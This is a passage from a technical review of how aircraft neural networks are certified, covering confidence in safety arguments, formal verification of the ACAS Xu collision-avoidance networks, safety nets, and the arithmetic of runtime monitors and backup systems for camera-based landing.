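Suppose that 600,000 taxi runs support the claim of 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. The 95% allows for luck in which runs the team happened to sample. It does not allow for the possibility that the team never tested on a wet runway, or that the recording equipment missed some of the failures. That is a doubt about the argument, and it can matter more than the number itself. If the engineers are 99% sure that the argument holds, but the failure probability would be 10⁻³ if it did not, the expected failure probability is

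0.99 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

This is three times the claimed value, and two-thirds of it comes from the 1% doubt.

Some researchers also calculate confidence in the argument itself. One approach assigns a probability to each claim and piece of evidence and combines them in a Bayesian network with the same structure as the argument. Another uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false.

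Critics object that the inputs are opinions. Asaadi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on such methods, say that dependence on subjective data makes the results hard to validate objectively and repeatably. An assessor who assigns 0.99 to the claim "the test runs represent service" has no large record of similar claims to check that number against.

The result also depends on how the author divides up the argument. If an assessor gives each of ten independent steps 99% confidence, the whole argument gets 90%. If a more careful author spells out the same reasoning in a hundred such steps, each also given 99%, the whole argument gets 37%. Methods that average the scores avoid this problem, but strong evidence for nine claims can then keep the average high even if the tenth is false. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods and found a plausible example for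 each in which it gave an implausible answer.

Putting numbers on doubts still has some use. The calculation above shows that a 1% doubt can outweigh the failure rate that a team spent years measuring, and someone who refuses to estimate such doubts may treat them as zero. To limit subjectivity, Asaadi and colleagues attach probabilities only to properties they can compare with measurements, such as the distance from the centreline. This makes the numbers easier to check, but it leaves out claims like "the fault tree is complete".

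### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby address these objections in an approach they call Assurance 2.0. They argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case, and they assess confidence by considering the support for the claims, the doubts people have raised, and the doubts that remain.

As far as possible, each step in the argument should be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. For the taxiing aircraft, "the network passed its tests" does not imply "the network is reliable enough in service". The safety case's author has to add the missing claims, such as that the test runs represent service conditions and that the recording equipment would have detected a failure. Reviewers then judge whether the evidence for each claim is strong enough to accept it, and a strong score on other claims cannot make up for one that fails.

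Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose a good network would pass a test with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05. Passing is then 19 times as likely if the network is good, and would raise an assessor's belief that it is good from 50% to 95%. Now suppose the developers of a good network would have followed an approved process with probability 0.95, and those of a bad one with probability 0.8. Learning that they followed it would raise the same belief from 50% to only 54%. These probabilities are still judgements, but each concerns a single piece of evidence, so two assessors who disagree can see which judgements they disagree about.

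The method also requires the team to look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. "The aircraft's shadow may confuse the network" is a defeater for the claim that TaxiNet follows the centreline in clear weather. The team has to refute each defeater, change the system or the claim, or record the defeater as a remaining risk that a named person accepts. Bloomfield and Rushby let the team combine probabilities across the argument only once it is sound in this sense, and mainly to compare versions of a case or decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

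This answers the complaint that averages hide fatal flaws, and it makes the score less important. But a learned component may not meet this standard. An engineer can check a formula for stopping distance deductively, but the claim that a set of images represents every runway, season and hour of the day will always rest partly on judgement.

The search for defeaters also depends on who does it. Boeing gave its university partners the network without telling them which images it had used for training, so they would not know in advance where the gaps were. The partners noticed the shadow only after thousands of simulated runs, when they compared images from different times of day.

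## When can mathematical proof replace a probability?

Thousands of simulated runs revealed that an aircraft's own shadow probably caused errors in TaxiNet, but no number of runs can show that a network never fails. A mathematical proof can show this for every input in a specified region, provided someone can define mathematically what the network should do there. Airborne collision avoidance comes closest to meeting that condition, because its networks receive a few physical quantities instead of an image and a trusted table already contains the right answers.

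### A table too large for the aircraft

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor is ACAS X. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. Instead of writing the rules by hand, the designers built a probabilistic model of how an encounter may develop after each possible action, had a computer work out the best action in each situation, and stored the results in a table.

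The horizontal table takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advice. It scores each of five options: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the new advice.

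The table still took up more than 2 gigabytes after engineers had thinned it out by a factor of about 180. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) compares this with the 512 megabytes in a current flight management computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the remaining time, so each network needs only the other five inputs.

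*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes each network as six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. With 50 units per layer, each network has 13,305 weights and constants. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks take about 2.4 megabytes, which agrees with the published figure of less than 3 megabytes. The networks are therefore more than 600 times smaller than the table.

But the compression loses information, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out, so a network may give advice that the table would not. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and they could make a mistake in an encounter that falls between any two tested ones.

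### Proof as a failed search for a counterexample

To verify a network formally, engineers write a property as two sets of constraints. The first describes a region of inputs, for example an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The second describes the required output, for example that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. A program called a verifier then searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input whose output breaks the second set of constraints. The property is false if the verifier finds one and proved if it shows that none exists.

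If every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can answer the question quickly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to try one by one. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

The two-neuron sign reader from the earlier neuron coverage example is small enough to verify by hand. It should report "lit" whenever the sign's brightness, a, is above 0.5, whatever the background's brightness, b. Its neurons' sums are u₁ = a − b and u₂ = a + b − 1, and it reports "lit" if z = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is positive.

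Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the network reports "lit" whenever a is at least 0.6. The verifier looks for an input with a ≥ 0.6 and z ≤ 0. In simplified form, Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, would proceed like this:

1. It treats each neuron's sum u and output h as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. It might start with a = 0.6, b = 0 and both outputs at 0, so that z = −0.5.
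2. It notices that u₁ is 0.6, so h₁ should be 0.6 as well.
3. Raising h₁ to 0.6 would make z positive, so it lowers u₁ to 0 instead, by raising b to 0.6.
4. Now u₂ is 0.2, so it sets h₂ to 0.2. This gives z = −0.3, and every constraint holds.

The input a = 0.6, b = 0.6 is a counterexample because the sign is lit but the network outputs "dark". The search found this mistake without trying every on/off combination, whereas the earlier tests missed it despite reaching 100% neuron coverage.

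Proving a true property takes more work than disproving a false one because the verifier has to rule out every possible counterexample. Suppose the engineer now claims only that the network outputs "lit" whenever a is at least 0.9.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Condition on b | Lowest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Between 1 − a and a | 0.3 |
| On | Off | At most 1 − a | 0.3 |
| Off | On | At least a | 0.3 |
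| Off | Off | At least a and at most 1 − a, which is impossible | None |

Since z is positive in every possible case, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after it has tried to repair that neuron five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each neuron can take. In the collision avoidance networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons often determined the state of all the others.

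Later verifiers often use straight-line bounds instead of splitting into cases. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so z in the sign reader is at least u₁ + u₂ − 0.5 in all four cases. The background brightness cancels out, leaving 2a − 1.5, which is at least 0.3 when a is at least 0.9. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, calculates such bounds for a whole network on a graphics processor and splits neurons only where the bounds are too loose.

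### What Reluplex found in the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all 45.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
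| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
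| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a second network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted it in 36 and left 5 undecided. The completed searches took about ten days of computing. On eight easier questions with a four-hour limit, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

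The counterexample to property 8 was a mistake by the network, because its output disagreed with the table. The researchers planned to retrain that network. For the counterexamples to property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

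The proved regions can also be tiny. Property 3 limits the distance to a 300-foot band and the intruder's direction to within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, and it also restricts the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The resulting region has about one 40-millionth of the volume of the input range that property 7 covers. It is far more important than its volume would imply because it contains fast head-on encounters, but the proof doesn't cover an intruder 2,000 feet ahead.

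### How large a network can verifiers handle now?

Developers of verifiers compare their tools each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN came first among the seven tools ranked in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again among 13 tools in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

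The ACAS Xu networks are now among the smaller entries in the competition. The 2026 competition included 186 combinations of these networks and the ten properties, and allowed each tool 116 seconds per combination. In 2017, some of these combinations took days to check or did not finish.

The organisers also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Its inclusion shows that the tools can attempt problems of this size, but doesn't establish what they can prove. Some of the questions about this network involve changing only one pixel, which is much easier to analyse than changing all 150,528 input values.

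Ladner and colleagues also describe a separate experiment that gives a better idea of what is practical. It ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, each with seven layers and trained to be easy to verify. For each of 60,000 combinations of image and network, the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds to decide whether small changes to the pixels could cause a wrong answer. It ran out of time on 5% of the combinations overall, and on 14% of those for the hardest network.

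Even when a verifier can decide the question, the answer may be unfavourable. One of these networks classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, but when every pixel could change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the verifier could guarantee the right answer for only 66%. For a second network of the same design, with changes of up to 8 steps, the verifier could guarantee the right answer for 35%. An aircraft system could not rely on a guarantee that is missing for a third or more of its images.

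### Using proof for learning assurance

In their joint report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how proof could support certification. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from sensor readings. Collins has also entered networks for estimating remaining life in VNN-COMP, to give verifier developers a realistic aviation problem. These networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs.

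Collins specifies three kinds of property for these estimators. Robustness means the estimate changes little when a few readings shift by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity means the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift steadily one way; for example, signs of greater wear do not lengthen the predicted life. The third kind requires the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

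EASA's learning assurance calls for evidence that a model is stable. Proofs of the first two kinds can provide that evidence around chosen points, but they cannot show that the model is accurate. For example, a network that always predicted 1,000 hours would be robust and would never predict a longer life for a more worn bearing. Only checking the third kind of property would reveal that the network is inaccurate, and someone who understands bearings has to supply the ranges for that check.

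### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

Collision avoidance has an unusual advantage because the original table gives the right answer for the whole range of inputs. Engineers can therefore use a design called a safety net, which keeps the network where it agrees with the table and stores the table's answer wherever it does not.

Christensen and colleagues summarise the first version, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021. That version fixed the speeds of both aircraft and the remaining time, and divided the other three inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier worked out which advice the network could give anywhere inside it and checked this against the table. The safety net stored every box where the verifier could not confirm that the network and the table agreed. In flight, the system uses the table's answer if the current situation lies in a stored box, and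 otherwise it runs the network.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and another, VerticalCAS, that advises climbs and descents. The DLR researchers had earlier divided VerticalCAS into 55 million cells. Christensen's team ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong, instead of proving agreement over boxes.

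| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

The researchers trained each network on every grid point and kept the best of five attempts. In flight, the system rounds each measured situation to the nearest grid point before looking up the answer. Overfitting, normally a fault, is harmless here because the network never receives an input it wasn't trained on.

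As long as the software runs correctly, the system therefore always gives the table's advice for the grid point it selects. There is no sample of test data, so there is no generalisation gap to estimate. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's generalisation objective with certainty rather than with a statistical bound, and their argument is sound for the grid.

The guarantee does not cover the space between grid points. Directions on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so the system treats an intruder 4 degrees to the right as if it were straight ahead. At 20,000 feet, this rounding shifts the intruder's assumed position sideways by about 1,400 feet. The original design interpolates between grid points, so its advice can differ from the system's near the boundary between a turn and "clear of conflict". Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between grid points, but only for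 one remaining time and one pair of speeds.

The claimed memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems, at 4.8 and 223 MiB, with a 4 GiB table that covers a much larger problem. Their safety nets reproduce only the best advice at each grid point, which a plain table with one byte per point could store in about 2 and 35 MiB. They estimate that more compact storage would cut the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, which would make it smaller than the plain table. For turns, however, the networks alone take more memory than the plain table.

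Safety nets may be more useful at full scale. In the simplified system for turns, both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, but the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal problem would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, over 20,000 times as many as the simplified version. Nobody has shown what share of those points a small network would get right.

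### What a proof leaves out

A safety net matches the table exactly, including its mistakes. The table comes from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and engineers evaluated it by simulating encounters. If following the table's advice leads to a collision in one encounter in 10,000, the safety net will have the same collision rate. Katz and colleagues' properties have a similar limitation, because a network can satisfy property 3 by advising a turn in the wrong direction. They suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to check that following the advice avoids a collision.

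Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts first. A neuron could therefore be off in the aircraft's computer and on in the verifier because the two add the same numbers in a different order.

Rounding errors can make a verifier give a wrong result. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that a network misclassified although a verifier had declared it robust there. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with hidden faulty behaviour that a verifier missed because of rounding. Both teams set out to produce failures, so their results do not show how often ordinary proofs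 are wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result.

Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly, and one that relies on the output tolerance no longer counts against another tool's proof.

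Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its test problems have known answers or hidden counterexamples. In 2026, a last-minute bug made one tool, Agate, return invalid counterexamples, and Agate finished last. An aircraft manufacturer that wants to replace tests with a proof would need good evidence that the verifier works, or a second program that checks each proof independently.

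Even a correct proof covers only the numbers that reach the network. If a sensor reports an intruder at 2,500 feet when it is at 1,700, property 3 does not apply. Engineers can allow for limited sensor errors by proving the property over a wider region, but this can take much longer. When Katz and colleagues checked that one network's advice stayed the same around a chosen input, widening the region tenfold in each direction increased the time from six seconds to four hours.

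For cameras, the first difficulty is stating the property to be proved. An engineer can describe "an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead" with two inequalities, but nobody can write inequalities that pick out every image of a runway from all possible pixel arrangements. Researchers have two main ways around this.

A proof can start from a labelled image and show that small changes do not alter the model's answer. One set of competition problems covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a microsecond, so thousands of such proofs would still leave almost every view of the runway unexamined.

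Alternatively, they can put a second network in front of the first to generate images from a few numbers. A taxiing problem in the competition does this with four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier can cover whole ranges of these inputs, but the proof then applies only to the generated images. Testing is again needed to check whether those images match what a real camera sees.

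### Combining a partial proof with a failure probability

A proof that covers only some inputs can still contribute to a probabilistic claim. Let π be the share of the operational profile that falls in the proved region. Since the network cannot fail there,

P(failure) = (1 − π) × P(failure in the unproved region)

In the cell-based model of Dong and colleagues, this amounts to setting the error probability of every proved cell to zero.

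For the sign reader, a short proof shows that the network is right whenever the brightness a is at most 0.5 or above 0.75. If 2% of signs fall between those values, the network's failure probability is at most 2%, even if it fails on every one of them. Establishing this bound requires no tests of the network, but it does require knowing what share of signs fall in that range.

To show by testing alone that a component fails on at most 3 in a million demands, a team needs a million tests without a failure. If a proof covers 90% of demands, the team only has to show that the component fails on at most 30 in a million of the rest, which takes 100,000 tests without a failure. However, these tests must all come from the other 10% of demands. On ordinary flights, only one flight in ten will provide a suitable test, so the team will still need a million flights. The proof therefore saves time only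 if the team can choose its tests, for example in a simulator or on specially arranged flights. The exception is a proof that leaves out no more than 3 demands in a million, which supports the claim without any tests.

The team also has to be right about the operational profile. If the unproved region receives 20% of demands instead of 10%, the upper limit on the failure probability doubles. Doubt about the proof can matter even more, just as a 1% doubt about the argument outweighed the measured failure rate in the taxiing example.

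The formula also assumes that the property rules out every dangerous failure in the region. Property 3 rules out a false "clear of conflict" but not a turn in the wrong direction. An engineer could therefore use it in a fault tree to reduce the probability of missing advice, but not the probability of wrong advice.

Outside the proved region, a collision avoidance system can fall back on its lookup table. A vision system has no such table, so its designers may have to rely on a monitor that estimates how uncertain the network is. With current methods, the proved share of a runway camera's operational profile is close to zero, so nearly all the evidence for its failure rate has to come from testing.

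## How much can monitors and backups lower the claimed failure rate?

Engineers who cannot show by proof or testing that a network is reliable enough can instead limit the consequences of its failures. They add a runtime monitor for the network and a simpler backup system that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. This arrangement, known as runtime assurance, can give the whole system a lower failure rate than the network alone.

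### A monitor, a backup and a switch

*ASTM F3269-21* (2021) is a standard practice for keeping aircraft systems within safe bounds when they contain complex functions, which can include learned components. Suppose a neural network uses a camera to guide an aircraft down to the runway. A monitor compares the aircraft's path with fixed limits. If the path leaves them, a switch disconnects the network and a conventional autopilot flies a go-around, climbing away for another attempt. Engineers develop the monitor, switch and autopilot to the assurance level that the function requires, but can develop the network to a lower one.

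Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applied the standard's 2017 edition, written for unmanned aircraft, to a learned component. It concedes that the component may still behave unexpectedly, but claims that the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. The architecture can do so only if the monitor detects the failure while the backup can still recover. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second on a normal 3-degree path descends about 3.7 metres every second. Suppose the monitor needs two seconds to confirm a fault, and the aircraft sinks another 15 metres before it starts to climb. If the fault begins below about 22 metres, the aircraft will touch the ground, on the runway or beside it, before the go-around takes effect, so a detection this late has to count as a miss.

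NASA has sponsored research into how much designs with monitors and backups can contribute. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) considers them as an alternative to today's development assurance. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Neogi, Young and Dill, 2022) points out that the effectiveness of runtime monitoring and similar measures is difficult to assess, and proposes a concept called assurance efficacy to address this.

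The FAA's research has not settled the question either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assessed runtime assurance and contingency management (planned responses to failures). Its summary calls for new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. The report does not assign a failure rate or assurance level to runtime assurance, so an applicant cannot cite it to justify a number.

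In July 2026, the FAA published a study of a much more demanding case, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. In it, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE build a safety argument for a learned system at level A, where EASA will not initially accept such systems. They argue from a few general properties of the system instead of a long list of objectives. If such a system relied on a monitor, the monitor would have to provide most of the reduction from the network's failure rate to 10⁻⁹.

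### The arithmetic

Five probabilities determine how safe a monitored system is. For a single landing, let

- λ be the probability that the network fails dangerously
- m be the probability that the monitor misses such a failure
- s be the probability that the switch fails to hand over control
- b be the probability that the backup fails once it is in control
- f be the probability of a false alarm

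The probability of a hazard is then approximately

P(hazard) = λm + λ(1 − m)(s + b) + fb

Suppose the network fails on one landing in 1,000. The monitor misses 1% of those failures and raises a false alarm on one landing in 100. The switch to the backup fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the backup fails once in 1,000.

| What goes wrong | Term | Probability per landing |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails and the monitor misses it | λm | 10⁻⁵ |
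| The monitor detects the failure, but the switch or backup fails | λ(1 − m)(s + b) | 10⁻⁶ |
| A false alarm hands control to the backup, which fails | fb | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The system is nearly 50 times safer than the network alone, but its failure rate is still twice the limit for a major failure condition. False alarms contribute as much to that rate as missed failures. If making the monitor more sensitive halved the misses but tripled the false alarms, the total rate would rise to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵.

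The most uncertain number in this calculation is usually m. It applies only to one network's failures, so a team has to measure it on that network's real failures and again after retraining. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1% of failures, the monitor has to detect about 300 failures without missing any. A network that fails on one landing in 1,000 takes about 300,000 landings to produce that many. The same number of landings without an undetected failure would demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁵ directly, by the formula 3/T, so measuring the monitor separately does not reduce the number of landings needed.

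The team can collect failures faster in a simulator or by flying in difficult conditions, but it has to show that these failures resemble those that occur in service. Injecting faults by hand is easier still, but it only tests whether the monitor detects those faults, which may have little in common with the network's own mistakes.

### When fog defeats both

The product λm is correct only if m is the miss probability given that the network has failed. Teams may be tempted to use an average over all conditions instead, which can be far too low because the conditions that make a network fail often make its failures hard to detect. Suppose 1% of landings are in fog:

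| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of landings | 99% | 1% |
| Probability that the network fails | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the monitor misses a failure | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to undetected failures, per landing | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Averaged over all landings, the network fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻³ and the monitor's miss probability is 1.5%. Multiplying these averages gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the true probability that the network fails and the monitor misses it is 5 × 10⁻⁴, about 30 times higher. Nearly all the network's failures happen in fog, where the monitor is much less reliable, so it misses 46% of them. Improving the monitor in clear air would barely reduce the risk. A simple visibility sensor that blocks landings in fog would remove almost all of it.

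This is the reason for EASA's demand that teams check whether the errors of redundant items are uncorrelated. For two components that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 0.001 and ρ is zero, both fail together once in a million demands. A correlation of only 0.1, which counts as weak in many fields, raises this to once in 10,000. The joint failure rate stays within a factor of two of the independent figure only if the correlation is below about 0.001. A test of 10,000 images is too small to show this, because even with a correlation of 0.1, the team would expect only one joint failure and would have a 36% chance of seeing none.

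### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby proved a theorem that avoids the problem of correlated failures in some systems. It applies to two channels, A and B, when either one is enough to keep the aircraft safe. Channel A is complicated and has a known probability p_A of failing on a demand. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails on any demand it could meet. The probability that B is imperfect is p_B. Then

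P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, the proof assumes the worst case, in which B fails on exactly the demands on which A fails, so the system fails with probability p_A. Since B is imperfect with probability p_B, the system's overall probability of failure is at most p_A × p_B.

Engineers can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect without assuming that the channels fail independently, because perfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Suppose A is a landing network that fails on one landing in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor and backup that make up B contain no dangerous faults. The probability that both channels fail is then at most 10⁻³ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ per landing. If they knew only that B fails on 1% of landings, they could not multiply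 the two rates, because B might fail on the same landings as A.

The theorem applies only if B can prevent the accident by itself, and in time, whenever A fails. Perfection covers only design faults, so the fault tree needs separate entries for failures of B's hardware, including any sensor or power supply it shares with A. The theorem also doesn't count accidents caused by false alarms.

The simple product also treats p_A and p_B as known numbers. An assessor is unsure about both, and one misunderstanding can make both estimates too low. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the team has misjudged how fast the wind can change near the ground, and that if so, the network fails on one landing in ten and the monitor is certainly imperfect. This possibility alone adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ to the expected failure probability, ten times the 10⁻⁵ from the simple product.

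The most restrictive condition for learned components is that B must have a real chance of being perfect. A check that compares the aircraft's height with a fixed limit might qualify. A second neural network that is known to make dangerous errors does not, so the bound is p_A, the same as without B. To claim any benefit from the second network, the team would have to go back to measuring m.

### How far to trust the learned part

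Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a system's safety should depend as little as possible on its learned parts. They want engineers to tolerate a network's faults by guarding it with simpler systems, rather than rely on the network being fault-free. With good guards, strong assurance for the whole system needs only weak assumptions about the network. Engineers had already used similar methods to include bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

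Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They criticise such work for often failing to assess realistically how much confidence is needed, given the possible harm.

The main objection is that many guards have to perceive the same surroundings as the network. A conventional program can check that an aircraft is not descending too fast, but it can't determine from a camera image whether the network has mistaken a taxiway for the runway. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the problem and conclude that both perspectives are needed. They suggest arranging guards in layers, where a guard may use machine learning if a simpler or different system guards it, with conventional software at the bottom.

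Satellite navigation could be used to monitor a camera-based landing system without relying on learned perception. But much of the camera's appeal is that it provides a second source of position. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Airbus, describes vision-based landing as independent of radio equipment on the ground and not directly reliant on satellites. If the satellite signals are jammed, the monitor stops working when the aircraft most needs the camera. Designers could keep the protection by requiring a go-around whenever the signals disappear, but the aircraft could then no longer land without satellite navigation.

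A backup is also easier to find in some phases of flight than others. A taxiing aircraft can stop, like the failed train that Bloomfield and Rushby give as an example of a safe failure. An aircraft on approach has to keep flying, so even a go-around needs a working source of guidance and enough fuel for another attempt.

### Checking a camera against the runway's known shape

One guard for a landing camera needs no second sensor. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, borrowed it from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver that picks up more signals than it needs can check whether they all agree on one position, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Valentin and colleagues apply the same idea to the four corners of a runway:

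1. The network estimates where each corner appears in the image, and gives each coordinate a standard deviation that expresses its uncertainty.
2. A conventional algorithm finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these estimates, using the runway's known dimensions.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from that position.
4. It divides each remaining difference by the network's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the total is too large, the system rejects the image.

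Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two independent checks remain. If the errors follow the normal distributions that the network predicts, the probability that the total exceeds x by chance is e^(−x/2). A limit of 23 therefore gives a false alarm on one image in 100,000. (As printed, the last step of the published algorithm rejects good fits and accepts bad ones, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

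Valentin and colleagues tested the method on LARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic runway images. They used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation, each cropped to show the whole runway. Their three versions of the network located the runway corners to within 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on average, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for a more standard design. The predicted uncertainties matched the actual errors well, but the researchers suggest enlarging the uncertainties by about 20% for safety-critical use.

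To test the integrity check, the researchers altered the network's answers as if it had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. The totals for the altered answers were clearly separate from those for the normal ones, so the check can detect a large error that doesn't fit the runway's shape. But the researchers made the error themselves and applied it to every image, so the experiment gives no value of m for the network's own mistakes.

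The check also misses some errors, because the algorithm has six unknowns to adjust and can fit many combinations of corner errors by changing the aircraft's calculated position. If errors shift all four corners as they would appear from further to the left, the fit is perfect but the calculated position is wrong. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. Glare or a bent camera mount could plausibly shift all the corners at once.

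Whether the system rejects an image also depends on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. If the differences give a total of 25, the system rejects the image, but if the network triples its standard deviations, the same differences give a total of 2.8 and the image passes. Passing it would be reasonable if the rest of the system allowed for the greater uncertainty, but an image can also cause a large error without increasing the estimated uncertainty.

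A single cause can make a network fail and also make its own uncertainty estimate unreliable. Klushyn and colleagues added uncertainty estimates to an already trained network that finds runway corners, and in normal conditions these estimates agreed closely with the actual errors. They then tried the system on a real approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, in fog unlike the conditions in the training data. The network failed in several frames, and the estimated uncertainty did not consistently reflect the failures. A navigation filter that combines the camera with other sensors would then give the wrong positions too much weight. Klushyn and colleagues therefore recommend additional protection, such as monitoring the images or checking integrity at the level of the navigation system. One foggy approach is not enough to establish how often such failures occur.

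### Conformal prediction

Other uncertainty estimates come with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal prediction, for example, uses a network's past errors to put a margin around its next answer. It works with any trained network and doesn't assume that errors follow a normal distribution.

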